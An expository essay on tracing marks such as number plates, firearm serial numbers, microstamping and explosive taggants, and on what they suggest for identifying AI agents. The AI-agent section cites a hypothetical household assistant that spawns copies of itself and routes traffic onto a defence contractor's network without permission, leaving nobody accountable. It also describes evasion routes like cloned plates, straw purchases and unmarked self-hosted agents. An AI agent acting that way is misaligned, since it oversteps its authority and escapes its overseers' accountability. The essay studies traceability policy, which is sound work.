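# Compelled tracing marks and their evasion: what firearms, explosives, printers and software show about identifying AI agents

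## What a tracing mark does and how it can fail

A tracing mark is information that someone attaches to a product or action so that others can later find its source. Four marking regimes have run long enough to leave a useful record: firearm serial numbers, taggants (identifying material that manufacturers mix into explosives), the tiny dots that colour printers add to each page, and the digital signatures on software. Researchers now want something comparable for AI agents, which are AI systems that act with little supervision. A vehicle licence plate is a simpler example with all the same parts.

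### The parts of a marking regime

A car in Britain is marked with a registration number. The government's guidance page *Displaying number plates* gives the format as two letters for the region of first registration, two digits for the date of issue and three random letters. The number is useless for tracing without a register, the records that link a mark to the name of a maker, buyer or operator. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) keeps the register for cars. Every registered vehicle has a registered keeper unless it is changing hands, according to *Vehicle licensing statistics, United Kingdom* (2025). The keeper may not have been the driver, so even a perfect lookup gives the police someone to question but doesn't identify the culprit.

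Binding is whatever makes a mark hard to separate from the thing it marks. A licence plate is weakly bound because it is a separate object from the car. Motorists can buy theft-resistant plates, which thieves cannot remove and reuse as quickly, but are not required to.

The point of compulsion is the party that the law or the industry requires to apply the mark, such as a factory, a dealer or a platform. For replacement number plates, it is the supplier. Anyone who makes or sells plates without registering can be fined up to £5,000, according to DVLA's *Register as a number plate supplier*. Suppliers must check that a customer has the right to the number and must keep records, as the transport minister Simon Lightwood explained in a written answer in September 2025 (*Vehicle Number Plates*, Parallel Parliament, 2025). Each plate must also show who supplied it, so the plate is itself a marked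 product.

Factories are a good place to compel marking because there are few of them and each has a lot to lose. Number plates come from far more suppliers. RAC's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk*, a motoring organisation's summary of an inquiry by members of Parliament, reports that the DVLA listed 34,455 suppliers in December 2025, many in private homes or small workshops and none subject to a background check. Officials were considering tighter checks a month later, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Vehicle Number Plates* (2026).

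A relying party is anyone who checks a mark before dealing with the thing that carries it. For example, a garage carrying out a car's roadworthiness test (the MOT) must fail the car if its plates break the display rules. A car park is also a relying party if its barrier opens only for certain registration numbers.

Designers most easily forget the rule for things that carry no mark. On British roads a driver without a proper plate risks a fine of up to £1,000, so a missing plate is itself a reason to stop the car. Using a vehicle that has no registered keeper is also an offence, as Lightwood noted in a further answer on 5 November 2025, published on Parallel Parliament. Without such a rule, leaving the mark off carries no penalty, and the people with most to hide will leave it off.

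### Four ways to fail

Unmarked supply consists of items that never carried a mark because they were made outside the industry required to apply one. This is a small problem for cars, which very few people can build at home, but a larger one for guns and software, which more people can make themselves. Enforcing a marking rule more strictly on factories does not help, because the rule does not cover items made elsewhere.

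A removed mark is one that somebody destroyed or made unreadable after it was applied. Ghost plates, which enforcement cameras cannot read, are an example. In September 2026 the Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* announced police trials of goggles that can detect them. The department lists cars with no plate at all as a separate problem. Such a car might have lost its plates or never had any, and a camera image does not show which.

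It is uncertain how common ghost plates are. The parliamentary inquiry reported that up to one vehicle in fifteen may carry a modified plate that breaks the rules, but this includes plates that cameras can still read. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, found non-compliant plates on 41 per cent of licensed taxis in a batch of 1,000 vehicle checks, and on 38 per cent in around 800 later checks. The RAC summary presents the drop as a sign that enforcement had an effect, but the evidence for this is thin. Even if every vehicle had been a taxi picked at random, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

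A wrongly held mark is a valid mark used by someone who stole it or got it under a false identity. One example is a cloned number plate, which carries the number of somebody else's legitimate car. The register then identifies an innocent person, even though it is working as designed. Members of the public contacted the DVLA 10,461 times in 2024 about fines or letters for vehicle use they did not recognise, up from 7,377 in 2020, according to Lightwood's answer of 18 November 2025 on Parallel Parliament. Some of those cases were clerical errors, and the count omits clones whose victims never got a letter, so the true number of clones could be higher or lower. The agency issued only 136 replacement numbers based on the 2024 reports.

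Issuers of many kinds of mark can respond to misuse by revoking the mark, which means publicly declaring that nobody should trust it any longer. Revocation helps only if the issuer learns of the misuse and those who rely on the mark check whether it has been revoked.

The remaining failure is the unused mark, which is present and genuine, but nobody reads it or its register doesn't identify anyone who can be reached. The DVLA had 52,898,866 vehicles on its database in October 2025 and could trace and contact the keepers of 49,270,958, according to Parallel Parliament's *Motor Vehicles* (2025). About 2,889,000 of the others were in the motor trade, where a vehicle may lawfully have no keeper. The agency could not trace and contact a keeper for the remaining vehicles, roughly 739,000 or 1.4 per cent of the database. Marks that nobody reads are harder to count, but before automatic cameras,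 nearly every plate on the road was probably unread at any given moment.

Fixing one kind of failure can make another more common. If goggles make ghost plates easy to spot, drivers who want to stay untraceable have more reason to use cloned plates, which look normal.

### Tracing, checking and deterring

Lawmakers want marks for three purposes, and a regime can serve one well and another badly. The first is tracing after harm, as when a car hits a cyclist, a witness notes the number plate, and the police look up the car's keeper. The second is checking before a transaction, while the party relying on the mark can still refuse to go ahead, as an MOT tester can. The third is deterrence, which works when people behave better because they expect to be traced or refused, even if neither happens in their case.

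A cloned plate passes the check at a car-park barrier because its number is valid, but a later trace leads to the wrong house. Conversely, police can use a number that nobody checked at the time to solve a hit-and-run a week later. A check also requires the register to give the relying party an answer within seconds. A trace can wait for a detective with legal authority, so a register used only for tracing can stay closed to everyone else.

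How well a tracing mark deters people depends on whether they believe it will identify them. Carr points out in *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers* that potential offenders who do not notice any change in policing may never take the higher chance of detection into account. A regime could therefore identify every culprit and deter nobody if nobody had heard of it, or seldom trace anyone and still deter many people who believed it worked. It presumably has the least effect on people who have already arranged for the mark to lead to someone else.

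### What would show that a mark works

Counts of successful traces are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are poor evidence, partly because the traced items are not a representative sample. ATF, the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, warns in a disclaimer to its own trace data that police do not trace every gun used in crime, that some of the guns they trace had no part in a crime, and that the guns they choose are not a random sample. ATF does consider the data representative of the guns that local offenders use in places with a policy of comprehensive tracing, but even there the sample contains only guns that police recovered. If investigators submit only items with a legible mark, the supply of unmarked items can also grow for years without lowering the success rate.

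The other trouble is that the police might have caught the same person anyway. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that the police recover 1,000 cars after robberies. They look up 300 of the plates and get the right keeper for 270, a success rate of 90 per cent. In 200 of those 270 cases, a witness or a phone record had already given them the name. The plate made the difference in 70 cases:

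(300 / 1,000) × (270 / 300) × (70 / 270) = 7 per cent

A typical trace statistic reports only the middle fraction.

A study by employees of Flock Safety, an American company that sells plate-reading cameras, had both problems. It credited the cameras with being "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime" in the United States. Johnny Nhan, one of two academics who oversaw the study, later said that the information police departments collect is "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistical analysis, as 404 Media reported in *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. The word "instrumental" also leaves unclear how many of the crimes would have gone unsolved without a camera.

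Comparisons between police agencies give better evidence. The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams studied 216 American agencies that installed fixed plate readers at different times. In their account in City Journal (2026), car theft fell by about 11 per cent over the following year relative to comparison agencies. Other property crime in the same places did not fall as much, which counts against a general drop in crime as the explanation. They also found that clearances of car thefts by arrest rose by about 16 per cent, but this result is less certain because arrests had already been rising before the cameras went up. That caveat appears even in the vendor's own summary, Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). The cars already had plates before machines began to read them, so the study is good evidence that reading unused marks can reduce theft, but it doesn't test the value of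 plates themselves. Testing that would require a place where cars have no plates, and there are hardly any.

Investigators can also sample things in circulation instead of things in police custody. For *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023), the British government used cameras at 269 roadside sites to observe more than a million vehicles, then checked whether each was taxed. An estimated 1.3 per cent of vehicles in traffic were not. This design avoids many of the biases in enforcement records, but it measures unpaid tax, not evasion of the mark. Like any audit by camera, it also counts a car as compliant if its plate is cloned from a taxed vehicle. Finding those cars would require inspecting the car as well as the plate. The government has postponed the next round, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicles statistics* page, so the 2023 figures are still the latest.

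### Why AI agents are hard to mark

An AI agent sends messages, buys goods or runs code with little supervision on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. A tracing mark for agents has to connect an action to the principal. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this "thin" identity, to distinguish it from the harder task of telling agents apart by their goals. Even thin identity is difficult, because an agent has no physical body to mark. It can copy itself, split into several agents or merge with others, and it can end within seconds. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the home internet and brings in smaller agents that run on another company's model. The household's traffic ends up on a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, the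 smaller agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the routing.

It is not obvious which of these things should carry the mark. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) chooses the instance, which is roughly one user's chat session with one system. Under its definition, asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance, so one person can create dozens in an afternoon. Existing labels do not reliably identify an instance. A user account distinguishes between customers but not between instances, and an agent's stated name proves nothing, since an attacker can give the same one. Honest users also have some reason to be reluctant to adopt a mark. Arbel and colleagues observe that anyone who runs an agent risks liability for what it does and would prefer, other things equal, that its actions were hard to trace back to them.

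How easily an agent can be traced depends largely on where its model runs. A vendor-hosted model runs on the servers of its provider or of a hosting company, which log each call against an account. The host is an obvious party for a law to compel, and its logs already hold most of what a register would need, although an account in a false name is a wrongly held mark. A self-hosted model runs on the operator's own machines, usually from openly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and no outsider has a log of its use. Unless the operator chooses to add a mark, the agent is unmarked supply, and people can set up such agents at home, quickly and in large numbers.

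Rented computers fall between the two. Chan and colleagues treat people who run a model on rented cloud hardware as running it for themselves. This is reasonable, because the hardware's owner may know who pays for it but may have no record of what the agent did.

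## Firearm serial numbers and dealer records since 1934

### Three federal acts

Many American gunmakers numbered their guns for their own bookkeeping before federal law required it. Congress first required makers and importers to put an identifying number on each weapon in the National Firearms Act of 1934, but only for machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, silencers and a few other types. Owners had to register these weapons with the federal government, which taxed every transfer. Early drafts of the bill also covered pistols and revolvers, but Congress dropped them, so the Act did not cover most of the guns that criminals used.

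The 1934 act created a central register, still in use, that records a weapon's successive owners. ATF processed registrations for about 5.8 million weapons in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Fact Sheet* for that year. The register may soon cover much less, because the Justice Department said in October 2026 that it would stop broadly enforcing registration for silencers, short-barrelled guns and certain other weapons (Williams, 2026, *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles*).

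The Federal Firearms Act of 1938 regulated the trade in ordinary guns. Anyone who made, imported or dealt in guns across state lines had to keep records of sales and hold a federal licence, which cost a dealer a dollar a year. The act also made it a crime to ship a gun with a removed or altered serial number across state lines. It did not require guns to have serial numbers, so a maker could still lawfully sell a rifle without one.

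The Gun Control Act of 1968 closed that gap. Licensed makers and importers must engrave or cast a serial number on every gun's frame or receiver, its main structural part. Regulations set a minimum depth and print size for the marking and also require the model, the calibre and the licensee's name and location, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). A serial number marked this way is much harder to separate from the gun than a number plate is from a car. The requirement applies only to licensees, so people who make a gun at home for their own use do not have to number it.

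The 1968 act also required the records that make serial numbers useful. Licensees must record every gun they acquire or pass on. A dealer who sells to a member of the public must record the sale and the buyer's details on Form 4473 (ATF, Federal Register, 2026).

### How a trace runs

ATF set up its National Tracing Center in 1972, and the centre is the only body allowed to trace guns for American police. When officers recover a gun, they read its markings and send the centre the maker, the importer if there is one, the model, the calibre and the serial number. The serial number alone is not enough, because two makers can use the same one.

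Staff at the centre contact the maker, who looks up the number and names the wholesaler that received the gun. The wholesaler names the shop, which finds the sale in its records and gives the centre the buyer's name from the Form 4473. ATF notes that the trace stops early if the police misread a marking or if any company in the chain has incomplete records.

The tracing centre has two shortcuts. Many large makers, importers and wholesalers let it query their electronic sales records directly, but only by serial number, and the data stays with the company. ATF's *Fact Sheet* on the centre calls this programme NTC Connect. Businesses that have closed must send their records to the centre within 30 days, and staff there can then search them.

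ATF's *General Findings*, an analysis of guns that police recovered in 1999, concluded that a trace alone generally cannot identify anyone who had the gun after its first retail buyer. Federal law does not require private owners to record a gun's sale, write down its serial number or report its theft. Some states require more paperwork, and a dealer who resells a used gun creates a new record that ATF's tracing centre can sometimes find. Agents can also interview each owner in turn, but ATF considered this too expensive to do for every gun crime.

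A trace is therefore most useful when the buyer and the criminal are the same person or live in the same house. A leaflet defending the tracing centre (ATF, October 2026) lists its successes. The gunman who attacked the Highland Park parade in Illinois in 2022 left his rifle behind when he fled. Police learned his name from the trace and arrested him within hours. After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in Butler, Pennsylvania, in 2024, the trace led to the rifle's original purchaser, but agents needed further intelligence to identify the gunman.

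### A register that nobody may search by name

In 1986 Congress banned ATF from ever keeping a federal gun registry (Mone, 2023, *ATF handcuffed by archaic records system*). Four separate provisions of federal law now prohibit one, according to *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026), published on a website run by the gun-control group Everytown. The records for ordinary guns are therefore kept by the companies that sold them, and the tracing centre has to ask those companies one at a time.

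The centre holds the records of closed businesses. It had about 1.3 billion images in June 2025 and was receiving some 6.8 million more records a month. Parsons writes that staff can look up a gun by its serial number but cannot search by name. According to the Federal Register, they also may not use character recognition to make the pages searchable. Police can therefore trace a gun to its buyer but cannot look up which guns a suspect has bought.

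Gun-rights groups do not trust this arrangement to last. Gun Owners of America argues that keeping the records for so long creates a de facto national registry, according to Bearing Arms' *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026). A House committee discussed the same concern at a November hearing, which Knighton (2026) covered for the same outlet in *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts*. The concern has some basis, because the images are already in one place and only the law and ATF's compliance with it prevent someone from running text recognition over them.

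In May 2026 ATF proposed to let licensees discard most records after 20 or 30 years and to apply the same limit to its own images, about 500 million of which are more than 20 years old. It argued that old records matter less than they did. Records up to 20 years old were enough for 89 per cent of successful traces in fiscal year 2024, compared with 73 per cent in 2014. The remaining 11 per cent still came to 49,920 traces, which is presumably where Parsons gets the estimate that the rule could hinder roughly 50,000 traces a year. A 30-year limit would have saved 20,543 of them, going by ATF's own table. (The text beside the table says almost 10,000, apparently because someone counted only the records between 25 and 30 years old.)

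ATF also argued that from 1985 to 2022 dealers could destroy records after 20 years, and that only 0.26 per cent of traces in fiscal year 2021 failed because a dealer had done so. But during those years the centre could still search its own old records from closed businesses, and the new rule would reduce those too. The rule was still a proposal when Parsons wrote in September.

### What the trace figures can support

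The tracing centre received 654,879 requests in fiscal year 2025, including some from abroad. ATF counts 477,401 traces that year as successful, meaning that they identified a purchaser. If both figures cover the same requests, the success rate was about 73 per cent. The rate is higher for guns that police recovered inside the United States. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* puts it at 79.8 per cent in 2023, up from 74.7 per cent in 2017.

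These rates are good evidence that makers number their guns and that the paperwork mostly survives, but much weaker evidence that tracing helps solve crimes. ATF claims in its leaflet that roughly 75 per cent of requests give police a usable lead, but about the same share end in a buyer's name, so "lead" probably means no more than that. ATF also says that traces play a critical part in solving thousands of crimes a year. Even ten thousand would be only 1.5 per cent of requests. This low share counts less against tracing than it seems to, because police often trace a gun when its possessor is already under arrest and they only need to find out where it came from.

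In 2022 and 2023, the buyer and the gun's possessor were the same person in 12.8 per cent of traces that reached a buyer, and different people in 55.8 per cent. In the rest, police had found the gun without a known possessor. Excluding these, the buyer had the gun in about 19 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent in the 1999 data, which came only from large cities. A successful trace therefore usually leads to someone other than the person police caught with the gun, though the buyer may still be a useful witness, or the trafficker.

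Investigators also use the time between a gun's last known retail sale and its recovery, which ATF calls time-to-crime. The median was 4.2 years in 2017, 2.1 in 2021 and 2.9 in 2023. ATF treats anything under three years as a possible sign of trafficking, and 49 per cent of the guns traced to a buyer in 2023 were recovered within that time. But the measure also depends on recent gun sales. Dealers sold an estimated 20.5 million guns in 2020, up from 12.4 million in 2019, and a rise like that means more of the guns recovered will be new ones, even if trafficking does not change.

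Everytown's February 2026 report, *The Supply Side of Violence*, estimates that traffickers will have moved 1.27 million guns between 2017 and the end of 2026. The estimate counts every gun recovered within three years of sale as trafficked, including guns stolen from honest owners and guns that buyers themselves used in crimes, but it leaves out trafficked guns that police never recovered or traced.

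ATF tried more carefully to separate theft from deliberate diversion by comparing the ages of crime guns with the ages of all the guns that dealers have sold. If theft supplied most crime guns, the two should roughly match, because a burglar takes whatever guns are in the house. But guns sold from 2020 to 2022 made up 23 per cent of sales over the previous two decades and 54 per cent of the traced guns sold in those decades that police recovered in 2023.

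The comparison assumes that thieves choose guns at random, which is its weak point. Someone who breaks into a gun shop gets new stock, and a recently bought pistol may be more likely than an old hunting rifle to be in a parked car. The comparison shows that recently sold guns turn up in crime far more than their share of sales would predict, but it is weaker evidence that their buyers intended this.

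The trace data is not a random sample of crime guns, but it is still useful for finding trafficking routes. *Foreword by ATF Director Dettelbach* describes three domestic pipelines that show up in the data but that no single trace would have revealed: one up the East Coast, one along the Mississippi and one in the Southwest.

### Why makers comply

Marking is an easy duty to impose on the gun industry because a small number of companies make nearly all the guns. Between 2017 and 2020, 14 per cent of licensed manufacturers produced 99 per cent of the guns made and distributed in the country. That is about 2,000 firms, based on the 14,603 manufacturers licensed in 2017. Each needs its licence to stay in business, and engraving a number costs little in a factory that already machines the part. A gun without a number would also be awkward to sell, because every wholesaler and dealer who handled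 it would act as a relying party and have to record its serial number.

Inspection probably matters less than these incentives. ATF carried out 8,472 compliance inspections in fiscal year 2025, 1,224 fewer than the year before, according to The Smoking Gun's *Trump's ATF Boasts of Wins After Shift in Priorities*. About 78,000 of the 127,739 active licensees were not collectors, so a typical business could expect an inspection roughly once in nine years. Inspectors recommended revoking 83 licences.

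The Smoking Gun reports that 44 per cent of inspections found violations. That figure appears to include 881 businesses that surrendered their licence or closed, and without them it is nearer 34 per cent. Within the licensed industry, the American system fails mainly in record-keeping. The ten most common violations were failures to keep records, complete forms, check identification or report multiple sales, and none concerned the marking of guns.

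### Why criminals can usually leave the number alone

Some criminals destroy the serial number. The 1999 analysis found obliterated numbers on 9 per cent of the semiautomatic pistols and nearly 5 per cent of the revolvers that police traced in 11 cities. These figures are very old, and they do not give a national rate, because ATF chose cities that had submitted a substantial number of guns with obliterated numbers, while police elsewhere often did not submit them. ATF's current fact sheet describes a programme for tracing such guns but gives no count of them.

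Removing the serial number creates new risks for the criminal. Possessing such a gun is itself a federal felony, which carried up to five years in prison at the time of the 1999 analysis. Forensic examiners can sometimes restore the number, and police can infer from the damage that someone in the chain expected trouble. Among handguns both sold and traced in 1999, 22 per cent had been bought in multiple sales, compared with 51 per cent of those with an obliterated number. The second figure is based on only 35 guns, but it is consistent with the idea that buyers whose own names are in the register have the most reason to remove a number.

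For everyone else, an intact serial number poses little risk, because it leads to another person. The simplest method is a straw purchase, in which someone who can pass the background check buys a gun for someone who can't or who doesn't want to appear in the records. Dealers are supposed to refuse such sales, but the buyer's identification is genuine. In 2022 a member of one trafficking group bought about 23 nearly identical Glock pistols from a single shop in Greenville, Mississippi, in five transactions over about four months. Everytown reports that the group moved more than 60 guns to the Chicago area and that criminals used some of them within a day of purchase.

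Theft and private resale also prevent a trace from reaching a gun's current holder. A stolen gun traces to the person it was stolen from. A gun resold privately, even legally, traces to its first buyer because the register still shows that person.

It is hard to say how much each route contributes. Most of the evidence comes from a survey of ATF agents about their trafficking investigations, which ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis* summarises. The table Everytown relies on counts investigations, each of which can involve a single gun or hundreds. It therefore doesn't establish Everytown's claim that straw purchases and unlicensed dealing (selling guns as a business without a licence) account for more than half of trafficked firearms. The table also covers only schemes that agents discovered and chose to pursue, so a burglar who sells one stolen pistol to a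 friend is unlikely to appear in it.

Tracing can catch straw buyers even when it cannot identify who fired the gun. Dealers must tell ATF when they sell two or more handguns to one buyer within five business days, and ATF compares these reports with later traces. In the Atlanta area in 2023, a dealer flagged young men who were buying rifles in bulk with cash. Investigators then used the serial numbers of about 116 guns to trace them to other dealers and other straw buyers, and prosecutors charged nine people with smuggling weapons to Mexico.

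### California's microstamping law

Investigators can't use a serial number when the gunman takes the gun and leaves only spent cartridge cases. California tried to solve this with microstamping, in which an engraved firing pin presses a microscopic code into each case as the gun fires. The state already had a roster of approved handguns, which the California Senate's *SB 452 Analysis* dates to 2001. From 2013, new models of semiautomatic pistol had to have microstamping to be added to the roster.

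Makers responded by holding back their new models. They could still sell pistols already on the roster without adding microstamping, and could sell newer designs in other states. CRPA's *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026) says that the rule made adding a new semiautomatic model "virtually impossible" and that the roster shrank every year. CRPA, a gun-owners' association, is suing the state over the roster, so it has an interest in blaming the rule, but later events support its account. In March 2023 a federal judge blocked the microstamping requirement and two others on safety features. An appeals court restored the safety requirements but left microstamping blocked, and new models began to join the roster. California added 25 on 3 September 2026.

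In the meantime, a state law of September 2023, SB 452, had removed microstamping from the test for the roster and moved the duty to dealers, according to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*. CRPA warns that the roster would freeze again if the court order lapsed. That seems to conflict with the state's account, because the roster law no longer contains the old requirement. The appeal was still undecided in September 2026.

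Under the new law, dealers will have to ensure that semiautomatic pistols made or delivered to them from 1 January 2028 can microstamp. The rule would also cover new copies of old designs, so makers could no longer avoid it by keeping new designs out of California. A code on a cartridge case would still lead police only as far as the gun's sales records, which usually end with its first retail buyer.

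This duty does not yet apply to anyone and may never take effect. The state found in July 2025 that the technology works. By 1 July 2027, it must decide whether microstamping parts are available at reasonable prices or microstamping pistols are readily available to buy. The mandate takes effect only if at least one of these is true. The law therefore provides for grants or contracts to get the parts made, but a reluctant industry could still delay the mandate by producing neither parts nor pistols.

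## Explosive taggants since 1977

Since 1971, American explosives manufacturers have had to print a tracing code on every cartridge and bag, giving their name and the place, date and shift of manufacture. Sellers have had to keep matching records. ATF used these codes in 240 traces in 1995, according to the National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998). The codes are much less useful after an explosion because the blast usually destroys the packaging.

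Identification taggants are tiny coded particles that the manufacturer mixes into an explosive. Some survive the blast, and investigators pick them out of the debris and look up the code. The best-tested taggant, developed by 3M, is a plastic chip made of coloured layers whose order forms the code. One layer is magnetic and another glows under ultraviolet light, which helps examiners find the chips. Separating the particles from the explosive would take a lot of time and resources.

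The code identifies a batch, so everyone who bought from that batch has explosives with the same code. A successful gun trace ends with one buyer, but a taggant trace can at best produce a list of the last legal purchasers, which will not include a thief.

A detection marker gives off a vapour that a machine or a trained dog can sense before a bomb explodes, but it doesn't identify the maker or the buyer. A 1991 treaty requires these markers in plastic explosives.

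### The American pilot

Between 1977 and 1980, ATF ran a pilot to test whether factories could add identification taggants during ordinary production and keep the records, and whether laboratories could recover and read the particles. Four manufacturers (Atlas, DuPont, Hercules and Independent) added the 3M taggant to 6.4 million pounds of packaged explosives such as dynamite, according to an interim report by the National Academies. ATF's 1997 *Progress Report* puts the amount at about 7.5 million pounds. Miners and blasters then used the explosives in their normal work.

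It produced reasonable figures for the cost of tagging at the factory. The evidence on recovery was weaker. Laboratory tests showed that the particles could survive, but the only field evidence came from poorly documented demonstrations and tests by an explosives makers' institute, and the results conflicted. *Taggants in Explosives* (1980), by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress on technology, added a few tests on cars and concluded that investigators could recover taggants after most bombings.

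A later test was less encouraging. In 1998, ATF staff took part in trials in Israel in which one vehicle bomb contained a pound of the same type of taggant, or millions of particles. High winds delayed the search until the next day, and ATF reported that the team found nine identifiable taggants in about 50 pounds of debris. Swiss examiners require at least ten matching particles before they call an explosive tagged, so they would have counted this bomb as untagged. ATF wanted further tests in better conditions.

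One prosecution involved explosives from the pilot. In 1979 a bomb in Baltimore, Maryland, killed a truck driver, and investigators found taggants in the debris. Their code helped ATF establish that its suspect had bought the same type of explosive from a dealer in Charleston, West Virginia. A jury convicted him in December 1979, as trial judge Kaufman noted in *United States v. McFillin* (1980), and he received a 30-year sentence.

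The US Attorney responsible for the case wrote that it "succeeded largely because of the discovery of taggants". Almost twenty years later, the National Research Council reported that people still disputed how much the taggants had mattered. In ATF's account, agents had developed a suspect before they made the trace, so the taggants may have confirmed what they already suspected. One case is also about as much as anyone could have expected, because the pilot covered less than a month of American high-explosive output at 1995 production rates.

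### The dispute over safety, cost and liability

During the pilot, the Senate considered a bill to require identification taggants and detection markers in commercial explosives and gunpowder. Manufacturers objected that development was unfinished, that adding a foreign substance might make explosives unsafe, and that the programme would be extremely costly and do little to help the police. Supporters replied that taggants were inert, that costs could be kept reasonable, and that any new lead was valuable because bombings were so hard to solve by existing methods.

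The Office of Technology Assessment mostly agreed with the supporters that taggants would be useful. It expected them to help against most bombers, though perhaps not against the most sophisticated terrorists and professional criminals. It had little data. Only about 15 per cent of the roughly 950 police chiefs it sent a questionnaire to replied, and the explanatory material had mistakenly implied that a taggant would identify the purchaser instead of a list of purchasers.

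The safety tests did not settle the question for either side. The office found no sign of safety problems with dynamite, water gels or black powder, although it wanted fuller testing before anyone tagged them all. But the 3M taggant reacted with one brand of smokeless powder, Herco, and with a material used in boosters, which are small charges that set off larger ones. The Herco tests used high temperatures and a mixture that was 50 per cent taggant, while the proposed dose was 0.05 per cent.

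Testers had reasons for using such high doses, though supporters could fairly call them unrealistic. A mistake at the factory can concentrate an additive, and a high dose can expose a slow reaction that might otherwise appear only after years in storage. The National Research Council's *Black and Smokeless Powders* (1998) reprints the office's view that nobody had shown a concentration below which the problem disappeared. The office concluded that manufacturers could not safely add the taggant to Herco until someone resolved the reaction.

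An explosion at a Goex plant in Arkansas in July 1979 made agreement harder. Goex blamed taggants in boosters it was reprocessing. The parties settled the resulting lawsuit out of court, and nobody has established that taggants caused the explosion or were even present. The four companies in the pilot eventually withdrew, citing the explosion and the compatibility tests.

The cost depended mainly on which materials the law would cover. The Office of Technology Assessment's baseline plan would have raised the price of explosives to users by about 10 per cent. Including blasting agents, the cheap mixtures that mines use in huge quantities, would have made the programme about ten times as expensive. Leaving out gunpowder would also have saved money, but the office thought this would make the programme much less useful, because so many pipe bombs contained it.

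Manufacturers also had a reason to dislike taggants that worked well, because a readable code identifies the maker and seller to a victim's lawyer as easily as to the police. The National Research Council thought taggants might lead to more lawsuits, but that plaintiffs would often struggle to win, partly because the bomber's crime comes between the sale and the injury. Westinghouse, which had developed a rival taggant, left the pilot after a disagreement over limits on its liability.

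Gun owners objected to taggants in gunpowder, which many of them buy to load their own ammunition. In the 1990s the National Rifle Association raised concerns about safety, cost and damage to firearms, doubted that taggants would help the police, and preferred to spend money on preventing bombings. Makers of sporting ammunition worried that an additive would change how bullets fly. Some smokeless powders already contain dyed grains, which help users recognise the brand and have also helped bomb investigators. These grains do not affect ballistics, which partly answers the objections, but they are made of propellant, so they are weak evidence about the effects of plastic taggant chips.

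Mining companies, which used about 90 per cent of American commercial explosives, feared that taggant particles would contaminate the material they mined. Contamination could also mislead investigators. If a quarry blasts gypsum with tagged explosives and the particles survive in wallboard, a bombed building may contain taggants that didn't come from the bomb.

Congress did not pass the mandate. In October 1980 a House subcommittee voted to stop ATF from spending money on taggant research, and similar bans recurred until 1993. The House Appropriations Committee reasoned that the technology was not advanced enough to justify further research. ATF spent nothing on taggant research between 1979 and 1996. The questions about safety stayed open partly because Congress had stopped the work that might have answered them.

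### Switzerland's mandate

Switzerland required taggants from 1980. It had suffered a series of terrorist attacks, and other European countries were worried about how easily people could get Swiss explosives, which owners did not have to lock up. The law that introduced taggants also introduced training and licences for buyers, and secure storage. The storage rules alone cut the number of shops selling explosives from between 200 and 300 to fewer than 50.

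Manufacturers and importers must tag explosives intended for blasting. The requirement does not cover military explosives, sporting gunpowder, fertiliser or explosives that users mix on site. At first, every product and batch needed its own code, but factories made so many mistakes that the authorities dropped this requirement after two years. Under the later rule, each manufacturer uses one code for everything it makes and changes it after six months or 300 tonnes, whichever comes first.

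The simpler rule produces less informative marks. One code can cover more than 50 products sold to as many as 300 distributors and users, and sales records do not include the code. Swiss officials told ATF that taggants always led them to the manufacturer and the period of manufacture, but not always to the purchasers. The United States had better records than Switzerland, but its marks usually burned, whereas Swiss taggants could survive the explosion.

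Compliance in Switzerland appears to have been good. Officials recalled that only one of the roughly 10,000 samples they had checked lacked taggants. Manufacturers put the extra cost at 4 to 7 cents per pound and reported no accidents. The lack of reported accidents is evidence against the worst fears about safety, although Switzerland makes a narrower range of explosives than the United States. It also has almost no mining, so its experience cannot settle whether taggants would contaminate minerals.

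The best-known evidence for taggants comes from Swiss clearance rates. Swiss police recorded 254 bomb attacks between 1984 and 1994. They solved 28 (44 per cent) of the 63 in which examiners identified tagged explosives, and 31 (16 per cent) of the other 191. (The National Research Council's table gives a total of 54 solved cases, but its rows add up to 59, which is also ATF's figure.) A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

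But the two groups of cases differed in other ways. Commercial blasting explosives came from a small, licensed trade, so a bomber who used them may have left a theft report or sales record. Many of the untagged bombs were small devices in places such as mailboxes, which presumably got less police attention. The figures also include safe-breakings, and arresting one repeat burglar may have solved several cases.

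Examiners concluded that an explosive was untagged if they found too few taggants, and they did not always look for them. Some tagged bombs may therefore be in the untagged group, especially where the search was poor. A careful search also finds fingerprints and bomb parts, so the recovery of taggants may partly be a sign of a good investigation.

Swiss officials told ATF that there was no causal relationship between taggants and the rate of prosecution. In 1996 they estimated that taggants had been part of the evidence in about 15 prosecutions since the law took effect. They valued taggants mainly as circumstantial evidence and for linking bombings to each other or to stolen explosives.

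The police solved 28 of the 63 tagged cases, but would have solved about 10 at the rate for untagged ones. Taggants therefore helped to solve at most about 18 extra cases in ten years, or 7 per cent of all the attacks. This estimate leaves out deterrence, which Swiss officials believed was considerable. Bombings fell, but licensing, locked storage and a calmer political climate could each explain some of the decline.

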